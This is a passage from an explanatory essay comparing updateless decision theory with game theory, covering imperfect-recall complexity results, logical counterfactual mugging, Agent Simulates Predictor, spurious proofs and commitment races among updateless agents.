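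The drawback is that these credences no longer seem to express what the agent thinks about where she is. In a second version of the twins' problem, one way of meeting the rule's conditions gives Dorothea a probability of 1/3 of being herself, and another gives 1/6. Both support cooperation, the best plan. Even with literal simulations, she could suppose that Theodora runs an extra one and ignores it, which changes the credences without changing which policies pass. It is hard to regard such numbers as evidence about Dorothea's situation, since the modeller chooses them to reproduce the slope of the plan's value. Cooper and colleagues say that they want beliefs that justify good policies, and such beliefs do exist, but a two-boxer who doubts that she is part of anybody's prediction has no obvious reason to adopt them.

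These beliefs need not even match what the agent sees. If twins wear shoes of different colours and the agent is sure that she is the twin whose shoes she sees, causal reasoning may fail to support cooperation. Cooper and colleagues therefore allow her to give credence to positions that don't match her observations. An updateless agent also cooperates, but without doubting the colour of her shoes.

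The approach fails if the dependence can be discontinuous. Suppose two inspectors examine an agent's policy before she faces Newcomb's boxes. Each votes to fill the opaque box only if the policy is to take one box with certainty, and one vote is enough to fill it. That policy is best, but an agent who expects to follow it sees no harm in taking both boxes. If she is the real agent, she gains $1,000. If she is an inspector's prediction, changing that inspector's vote makes no difference, because the other still votes to fill the box. An agent who reasons causally therefore rejects the plan however she divides her credence between these possibilities, as long as she gives some of it to being the real agent.

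She could endorse the plan only by giving credence to a situation that the plan rules out, such as being the second inspector's prediction after the first has voted no. Cooper and colleagues prove a more general result about theories of self-locating belief that give credence to real copies of the agent and none to impossible situations. For some problems with discontinuous dependence, no such theory makes the best policy acceptable to a causal decision theorist. The discontinuity matters here because if each inspector instead voted in favour with the same probability as the agent takes one box, the best plan would give her a 1-in-2,000 chance of taking both boxes, and she could endorse it.

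### What it costs to find the plan

Taylor's hope for a faster method was only partly justified. With perfect recall, a computer can find the best plan in polynomial time, so the time needed doesn't grow exponentially with the size of the game tree. Tewolde and colleagues show that without perfect recall, even deciding whether some plan reaches a given payoff is NP-hard. No one knows a method for such problems that is fast in every case, and most computer scientists believe that there isn't one. The problem is NP-hard even in trees with one information set and at most three moves on any path, and in slightly deeper trees without absentmindedness. Under a standard assumption, no fast method can get arbitrarily close to the best payoff in every case.

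A plan's value is a polynomial in the probabilities it assigns, as 4*p* − 3*p*² is for the driver. Tewolde and colleagues show that one can turn any polynomial into the value function of a game tree. Solving these trees is therefore as hard as maximising polynomials, which can have very many peaks. cousin_it was right that a program to solve such trees would be easy to write, but it might not finish on a large tree.

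Finding a strategy that a causal thirder can endorse is easier in one respect. A program can start from any strategy and keep making small changes that raise the expected payoff until it finds no more. But this may take very long, and Tewolde and colleagues prove that the search is at least as hard as any problem in a class called CLS, which includes many problems that can be attacked by gradual improvement. Researchers have no fast general method for those problems either, though for most of the familiar games this search can't be NP-hard unless a widely held conjecture is false.

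The evidential solution is less well understood. In games without absentmindedness, it coincides with the causal one, so the same CLS result applies. With absentmindedness, Tewolde and colleagues knew of no exact complexity classification for finding an evidential solution, but they showed that it is NP-hard to decide whether every such solution reaches a given payoff. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extended the study to games with several players. In these games, an equilibrium of the causal kind always exists, but a Nash equilibrium may not.

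These results concern the worst cases, and the driver's problem can be solved by hand. For larger problems, though, they count against Wei Dai's suggestion that an agent could simply work out the plan again whenever it has to act. An agent can quickly check a strategy it remembers by computing some slopes, but finding the best strategy from scratch may be infeasible. An agent with limited computing power therefore has a practical reason to plan once, keep the result, and only check it when it has to act, which is close to what Aumann, Hart and Perry recommended.

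### Choosing among the strategies that pass

The theorems guarantee that the best plan is among the strategies a causal thirder can endorse, but they don't give her a way to choose among them. She can't choose by asking which looks best from where she is, because in the problem with three exits she would then toss a fair coin instead of following the best plan.

She could choose the endorsed strategy with the highest value as judged in advance. That always works, but it saves no computation. The best endorsed strategy is the best plan, so finding it is as hard as finding the plan. Tewolde and colleagues list deciding whether any endorsed strategy reaches a given payoff among their NP-hard problems. Taylor concluded in her post that an updateless agent can be seen as reasoning causally with thirding, and also having some method of making sure that its policy is the best overall and not just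 locally.

One commenter on *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* saw that it would be circular to defend choosing by value in advance on the ground that it gives the best result in advance. The commenter's other reasons are that an agent who chooses this way has no motive to rewrite itself or to hide evidence from its later self, and that the rule is simpler than its rivals and still works when the agent can't randomise. These reasons have some force, but somebody who thinks that the present moment has special authority could grant all of them and still ask why they bear on what to do now. In Halpern and Pass's account of games with imperfect recall, players by definition choose their strategies before the game and are committed to them.

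More modestly, a causal decision theorist can use the value in advance only to decide what to expect of herself at other points, much as drivers rely on a convention about which side of the road to use. Given that expectation, she has an ordinary reason for each act and never has to choose one that looks worse to her at the time. If she had no earlier plan, she would have to compute the best one to know what to expect, so she would do the same computation as an updateless agent and differ only in how she justified the act.

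In problems with predictors, her justification also depends on her beliefs. If she is certain that she is the real agent and that nothing she does now affects the prediction, she has no causal reason to take one box, even if she knows that one-boxing is the best policy. An updateless agent with the same certainty still takes one box.

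## Problems that a game tree leaves out

Anyone who solves a game tree takes as given the probabilities of the chance moves and the payoff of each strategy for each way those moves may turn out. The player may not know which card the dealer turned up or which exit is ahead, but she is assumed to know everything she could calculate. Real reasoners, including computer programs, often don't know facts that they could in principle calculate. Some of the problems that interested people on LessWrong depend on this kind of ignorance, and they are the best remaining candidates for something updateless decision theory added to game theory.

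### A coin made of arithmetic

Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009) replaces the coin in counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi. Omega announces that the 10,000th decimal digit is 8 and, because 8 is even, asks for $100. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid on an even digit. People on LessWrong call such a fact a logical coin, and uncertainty about it logical uncertainty. Nesov was attacking the intuition that a coin could have landed differently but a mathematical truth couldn't have been different.

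An agent that hasn't calculated the digit may reasonably give odd and even a probability of ½ each, which makes a policy of paying worth $4,950, as it was with a real coin. But the usual axioms of probability give every provable statement a probability of 1, so a prior that obeys them assigns probability 1 to the digit being 8, and the best policy under that prior is to refuse. With a real coin, "before learning" can mean before the toss, but the digit was always 8, so here it can only mean before the agent worked it out. The advice to follow the policy that is best under the prior is therefore incomplete until someone specifies how much reasoning has gone into the prior.

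A game theorist could draw the digit as a chance move with probability ½ each way. cousin_it thought that paying was probably right in this version too, but that his game-tree model lacked the detail to show it.

The game tree doesn't show how Omega picked the digit. If Omega picked the position at random, ½ is an ordinary probability and the tree is fine. But someone who has already computed pi could always pick a position where the digit is even and collect $100 every time from an agent who pays. When a commenter raised this, Nesov answered that Omega isn't trying to win and would run the game whatever the digit was.

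Omega also has to know what the agent would do in a situation that can't arise. The 10,001st digit is 5, which is odd, so Omega must determine whether the agent would have paid if the digit had been even. Suppose the agent's program calculates the digit and pays only if it is odd. If Omega ran the program unchanged, the program would pay. Nesov's Omega instead finds the step where the program has worked out that the digit is odd, changes the result to "even", and runs the rest. The altered program doesn't pay, so the agent gets nothing.

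A critic in the comments asked how Omega would do this when asked what the agent would do if 0 were odd. The critic concluded that even for a digit of pi there is no objective answer, and that Omega's verdict depends on how it is programmed. Nesov replied that an agent's knowledge of a distant digit all comes from one procedure and is therefore easy to isolate, whereas the fact that 1 is odd affects much more of its thinking. This is plausible for the digit, but it makes the surgery a matter of degree, with no obvious point at which it stops making sense.

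The same critic noticed that the difficulty disappears if Omega only asks what the agent does when *told* that the digit is even. Omega can then give the program that input and run it. An ordinary game tree covers this case because the digit arrives as an observation. The difficulty arises only when the agent checks the digit for itself.

### What a designer would want

cousin_it gave an argument for paying even then, in *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* An AI has to write a program that will face the logical version of counterfactual mugging. The AI can't calculate the millionth digit of pi, but the program will be able to, and whatever the program wins or loses goes to the AI. The AI has only to decide whether the program should pay if asked. This amounts to accepting or refusing a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. An AI that thinks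 both equally likely accepts, so it writes a program that pays. Yet by the time the program pays, the digit may be as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4.

This works even if the AI has some evidence about the digit. If it gives probability *q* to the digit being even, a program that pays has an expected value of 10,000(1 − *q*) − 100*q*, which is positive when *q* is below 100/101, or about 99%. The AI would write a program that refuses only if it had already calculated enough to be almost certain that the digit is even.

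This explains why a designer would want the program to pay, but a causal decision theorist could still say that the program has no reason to pay. The argument also gives different results for different designers. As one commenter pointed out, if the "coin" were whether 1 equals 1, the designer would have known the answer in advance and would never have agreed to pay. So what the program should do depends on how good its designer was at arithmetic, and an agent that had no designer would have to imagine one to use the argument.

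In September 2013, cousin_it and Paul Christiano worked on this problem at a workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI safety. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* describes the agent they wanted. It would inherit a "logical prior" from creators who couldn't calculate the digit, so it would pay Omega, but it would still calculate the digit when offered an ordinary bet. Suppose a bet wins $3 if the digit is odd and loses $1 if it is even. Under the prior, accepting without calculating is worth $1, while calculating first and accepting only if the digit is odd is worth $1.50.

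Their algorithm can give weight to two versions of arithmetic, one with an extra axiom that the digit is even and one with an extra axiom that it is odd, although one of them must be contradictory. It estimates what a choice leads to by sampling valid proofs that assume the agent makes that choice and end with a payoff. The chance of sampling a proof depends on its length. The algorithm also chooses which program to run next instead of choosing an act directly, so "calculate, then bet" is one of its options.

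A game tree would give the same advice on both problems if it treated the digit as a chance move and calculation as a way of observing the digit. The algorithm adds a method for working out where each branch leads, which a tree takes as given. cousin_it reported that the algorithm solves the problem "given a suitable prior", but the workshop didn't settle where that prior should come from.

### Agent Simulates Predictor

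Gary Drescher devised a version of Newcomb's problem in which being a better reasoner makes the agent poorer. The predictor is too weak to simulate the agent, but it understands the agent's decision theory and knows roughly how much computing power the agent has. The agent is powerful enough to simulate the predictor in full. If it uses updateless decision theory in the form Drescher had in mind, it reasons as follows:

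1. It simulates the predictor and learns what the forecast is.
2. The forecast now has probability 1, and it keeps that probability whichever act the agent considers.
3. With the forecast fixed, taking both boxes brings $1,000 more, so the agent takes both.

The predictor can follow this reasoning without simulating anything. It concludes that the agent will take both boxes, so it leaves the opaque one empty and the agent gets $1,000. An agent would get $1,000,000 if the predictor could tell that it would take only the opaque box.

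This is the one problem of the five that cousin_it's game-tree model could not handle. A commenter tried anyway, by treating the forecast as something the agent observes before it acts. There are then four policies without randomising:

| Act if the forecast is one box | Act if the forecast is two boxes | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| One box | One box | $1,000,000 |
| Two boxes | Two boxes | $1,000 |
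| One box | Two boxes | $1,000,000 or $1,000 |
| Two boxes | One box | $1,001,000 or $0 |

The last two payoffs depend on how the predictor works, because either forecast would be right about an agent that does what the predictor expects and wrong about an agent that does the opposite. Always taking one box is best unless the predictor would forecast one box for the agent that does the opposite with probability above 1000/1001.

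So game theory gives the profitable answer here too, once someone has drawn the tree. But Drescher's agent goes wrong before it has a tree, because it works out the forecast while it is still comparing policies, and the forecast then looks the same under all of them. Ignoring observations doesn't help, because the agent hasn't observed anything. cousin_it replied that logical uncertainty had to be "tackled head on", and the commenter accepted that the diagram doesn't replace a theory of which diagram to draw.

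Two formal examples show that more computing power isn't always harmful. In both, the predictor fills the box if it finds a proof that the agent will take one box, and the agent looks for proofs about the outcome of each act.

In one example, the agent's axioms are strong enough to prove that the predictor's axioms never lead to a false conclusion. The agent can then prove that the opaque box is full if and only if it takes one box, so it takes one. In the other example, the predictor has the stronger axioms. The agent can trace the predictor's whole search but can't prove that the predictor's axioms never lead to a false conclusion. The agent takes both boxes, and the predictor leaves the opaque box empty. Perhaps an agent that can't prove the predictor is reliable is right to take both.

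The second agent still evaluates taking one box in a worrying way. It proves that if it takes one box, it gets nothing. In logic, an "if" statement with a false first half counts as true, so if the agent in fact takes both boxes, this statement is true, but so is "if it takes one box, it gets $1,000,000". The agent happens to find a proof of the first statement and not of the second. cousin_it's workshop notes call a proof like this "spurious" if it first works out what the agent will do and then assumes that the agent does something else. Favouring short proofs should filter out many spurious ones, since a "natural" proof doesn't have to simulate the agent. But a commenter on cousin_it's earlier post objected to a similar rule for Omega, arguing that if there happens to be a very short proof of the digit's value, an agent may be unable to arrange a shorter proof that it would pay, and it's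 unclear why it should lose money for that.

### New theory or open problem

On one reading, updateless decision theory is new in addressing problems that a game tree leaves out. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) treats choosing a policy instead of an act as the first of two ideas behind the theory, and game theory clearly had that idea. But Wei Dai's algorithm also needs the logical consequences of each output, which the standard game tree cannot represent. Nor can it represent a player who must decide which of her own calculations to ignore. Drescher's agent loses $999,000 by using a true conclusion that it reached by valid reasoning, a kind of mistake nobody in the 1997 debate considered.

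The other reading is that the theory has no agreed account of what would follow if the agent chose differently, so its settled part is what game theory already had. Work on partial answers supports this reading. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, presents logical induction as one way to assign probabilities to unproved statements. A logical inductor gives each statement a price each day, as if it were a share, while a slow process keeps proving theorems. The prices must be set so that no polynomial-time trader with limited risk can make unlimited profits.

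"Before learning" could then mean "at the prices of day *n*", but someone still has to choose *n*. In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, abramdemski (2017) asked whether there is a principled way to avoid the chaos of very early prices without learning things that the agent ought not to use. The prices also don't supply the missing account, because an agent can read from them how likely another program is to cooperate, but not what that program would have done if the agent had chosen differently.

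Some people on LessWrong would settle for an agent that ignores its observations when it chooses a policy but uses everything it can calculate. Such an agent pays when Omega tosses a real coin and refuses when Omega uses a digit that the agent can compute. It never has a reason to avoid thinking, and its supporters doubt that anyone will often meet a logical counterfactual mugging. Their proposal draws the same line as a game tree, between chance and arithmetic. The drawback is that the agent takes both boxes in Agent Simulates Predictor.

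More recent work hasn't settled the matter. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study when an agent's properties "tile", meaning that the agent keeps them over time. This generalizes cousin_it's question about what program an AI would write. They sketch results for several versions of updateless decision theory rather than one accepted version.

The prior itself also poses a problem. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls the theory elegant but notes that it makes sense only if the earlier self "can foresee all possible situations". Anyone who draws a complete game tree has already done this. LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, a reference page last edited in May 2026, says that the theory works well in well-defined problems that the prior makes likely, but that in some senses it "does not learn". The open-minded variant lets the agent change some of its probabilities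 without fully updating on the evidence.

Both readings are partly right. People on LessWrong found a problem that the game tree leaves out and showed with specific examples that it can cost an agent money. But they don't yet have a general solution, and when they agree on what the agent should do, it is usually because someone has found a convincing tree.

### More than one planner

Drescher introduced his problem as a single-agent version of a difficulty that also comes up between several agents. In the exchange on the driver, the commenter who warned about several agents meant situations with more than one planner.

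Suppose two updateless agents play the prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs as in the earlier example of programs that read each other. If both run the same program, its output determines both acts, so each planner compares 3 for mutual cooperation with 1 for mutual defection, and cooperates. If the programs are unrelated, each planner must take the other's policy as given and gains 1 by defecting, whatever that policy is. Choosing in advance doesn't change this. If the programs are similar but not identical, a planner needs to know how the other's policy would change if its own did, and the theory has no general answer.

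Refusing to update can make things worse. Suppose two agents each demand a share of $10, and both get nothing if their demands total more than $10. An agent that will demand $9 whatever it learns gets $9 from anyone who responds by demanding $1, but two such agents get nothing. Each agent would like to commit before thinking about the other, because an agent that learns of the other's commitment does best to give way. LessWrong members call this a commitment race.

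*Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* accepts that updatelessness is exactly right for someone who wants only the highest expected value under a given prior. But it argues that updateless agents are likely to do worse on average in complex environments, because they coordinate badly and can get stuck with a poor prior. It also reports that Yudkowsky is more optimistic and expects superintelligent agents to be clever enough to avoid commitment races.

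Wei Dai combined several planners with a logical coin in one problem. Omega uses the millionth digit of pi to decide which of two agents controls the universe, one that cares only about paperclips or one that cares only about staples. Whichever is in control can make 10¹⁰ of what it wants or 10²⁰ of what the other wants. Before calculating the digit, each would agree that the winner should serve the loser, since an even chance of 10²⁰ is far better than an even chance of 10¹⁰. After calculating it, the winner knows that the loser has nothing to offer in return. To keep the bargain, the winner would have to care about a world it knows to be impossible and believe that the other agent would have kept the bargain in that world.

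Oesterheld and Conitzer have tried something more modest, according to *Math for AI safety*. They suppose that several people would each tell an agent to play a game as well as it can. They ask whether these people can change the agents' options and incentives, without having to predict how the agents will play, so that no person ends up worse off. This avoids the question of how one planner should reason about another.

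### Models of the players themselves

Some game theorists had already noticed in the 1990s that the tree describes too little of how a player thinks. Halpern, who had complained that information sets can misdescribe what a player knows, proposed a richer model that drew on work in computer science. It includes a language for stating explicitly what a player knows about the strategy she is using. Piccione and Rubinstein noted that his was the only paper in the symposium to enrich the model in this way, and that other game theorists thought the standard tree was adequate. They also remarked that economists commonly leave out the procedures people use to make decisions.

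Binmore's call for algorithmic models of players went further. Drescher's problem shows why one might want them, because the outcome depends on how the agent and the predictor each reach their conclusions, which a list of their options and payoffs leaves out. Neither Binmore's call nor Halpern's model specifies what an agent should do about a digit of pi, so they don't show that game theory had the answer first. But Binmore asked for a theory of players as algorithms thirteen years before Wei Dai proposed one, which suggests that at least some game theorists would have recognised the problem.
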